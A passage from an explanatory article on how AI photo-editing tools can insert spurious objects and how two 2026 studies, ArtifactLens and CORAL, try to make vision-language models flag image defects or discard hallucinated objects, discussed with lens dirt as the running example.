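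### When the repair adds an object

Photo-editing tools that fill gaps with generated content have already put objects where dust was. Adobe's generative removal tool replaced a dust shadow with a moon-like disc in a picture by Mitchell, a photographer. The next day, it added another in a photograph from the same shoot. This time the faint shadow lay behind a light-coloured bird, and by his account the tool replaced the bird with the moon.

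The cause of the "UFO" in Drew Geraci's photograph of the Moon is less certain. Geraci removed a few sensor spots with the same kind of tool, cropped the picture and then ran Adobe's noise reduction, which created a new file. When he undid the crop, he found an orb that was not in the files on his camera. He concluded that the noise reduction had turned a trace of the removal into the orb, but he told PetaPixel that he couldn't reproduce the effect.

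When he posted the edited picture on Facebook, the most common answer was that it showed a UFO. A chatbot given the same file might give the same answer, and being better at recognising lens dirt wouldn't help, because the dust was no longer visible. Users should therefore upload the file as the camera saved it.

### Examples of what to look for

Models often fail to report faults they can recognise, but carefully chosen instructions and examples can change this without retraining. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) tried this with deformed bodies in AI-generated images. Their system asks a separate question about each type of defect, such as an extra arm. For each question, it crops the relevant parts of the image, such as each person, and shows the model every crop together with the whole image. If the model answers "yes" for any crop, the system flags the image.

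Each question also comes with ten labelled example images that resemble the one under examination. In one variant, the examples come in pairs of similar images, only one of which has the defect. The photographs that Choi and colleagues took through clean and dirty films could supply such pairs for lens dirt. The model that examines the images also writes and revises its own instructions. The first versions of these instructions tended to limit reports to cases where the model was very confident, which made results worse because models already report too few defects.

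Averaged over five collections of images, the share of defective images that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged (its recall) rose from 43.5% to 90.6%, while the share of its flagged images that really had a defect (its precision) fell from 81.7% to 75.5%. GPT-4o's recall rose from 13.5% to 86.5%. Both models are now old, but they could evidently recognise these defects much better than their ordinary answers suggested.

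The seemingly small fall in precision means many more false alarms. Suppose 200 of 300 images have a defect, about the same proportion as in these collections. Based on the average figures, Gemini alone would find 87 of the defective images and wrongly flag about 20 of the 100 others. With ArtifactLens, it would find 181 and wrongly flag about 59. A similar system for lens dirt might dismiss more than half of the real balloons as dust.

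The study's main score, F1, combines precision and recall but gives little weight to wrongly flagged images. Gemini's score rose from 0.560 to 0.817, but a program that flagged all 300 images would score 0.80.

Most of the gain came from the example images. Removing them lowered the average F1 of the four commercial models in the comparison by 0.265, while removing the improved instructions lowered it by 0.022. Replacing the separate questions and crops with a single question about the whole image lowered it by 0.051. This last result doesn't isolate the effect of zooming, because the change also removed the division into types of defect.

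The system needs few labels by the standards of this research. With 400 labelled images, F1 was still 0.744. But success with one type of defect doesn't guarantee success with another. When Burgess and colleagues applied the examples and instructions to misshapen objects, Gemini's F1 rose only from 0.401 to 0.403. Lens dirt would need its own examples and test.

### Discarding objects without visual support

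Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, take the opposite approach and remove objects from an answer if the image doesn't seem to support them. Their method, CORAL, makes two altered versions of the image, one by adding random noise and the other by subtracting the same noise. For each word in the answer, it measures how far the model's score for that word falls with each version. If the two falls are Δ₁ and Δ₂, it calculates:

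M = |Δ₁ + Δ₂| − |Δ₁ − Δ₂|

Suppose the score for "fork" falls by 2.0 with one version and 1.6 with the other. M is then 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, which suggests that the word depends on something in the image. If the score for "shrimp" falls by 0.5 with one version and rises by 0.7 with the other, M is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0. The method assumes that for words without visual support, M is positive as often as it is negative.

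This symmetry lets the software estimate its own errors. If 20 words have an M of at least 1 and two have an M of −1 or lower, then about two of the 20 are probably unsupported too, a false discovery rate of 10%. CORAL chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate below a chosen limit and discards the words below that threshold.

Liu and colleagues set a 10% limit on the false discovery rate and tested three open models on questions about objects in photographs. On the hardest questions, the average rate fell from 9.7% to 7.6%, and the share of real objects that the models kept rose from 53% to 87%. The average was already below the limit without the method, and most of the improvement was in keeping real objects. This is surprising because the method works by discarding words, but it may partly reflect the test, whose questions name the candidate objects.

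When Liu and colleagues tried limits from 1% to 20%, accuracy was best in the middle of the range, because the lowest, strictest limits made CORAL also discard objects that were in the picture. The method needs the model's internal score for each word, so outsiders can't add it to commercial chatbots that don't reveal these scores.

Liu and colleagues did not test lens dirt either, and CORAL would probably miss it. When an answer names only one object, CORAL has almost no data for estimating an error rate, and it assumes that an unsupported name has an even chance of a positive M. A more basic problem is that "balloon" does have visual support in the harbour picture. The model chose the word because of a round grey patch, so if noise hides the patch, the score for "balloon" should fall with both versions of the image. CORAL would then keep the word, because it tests whether an answer depends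 on the image but doesn't check whether the mark came from the scene.
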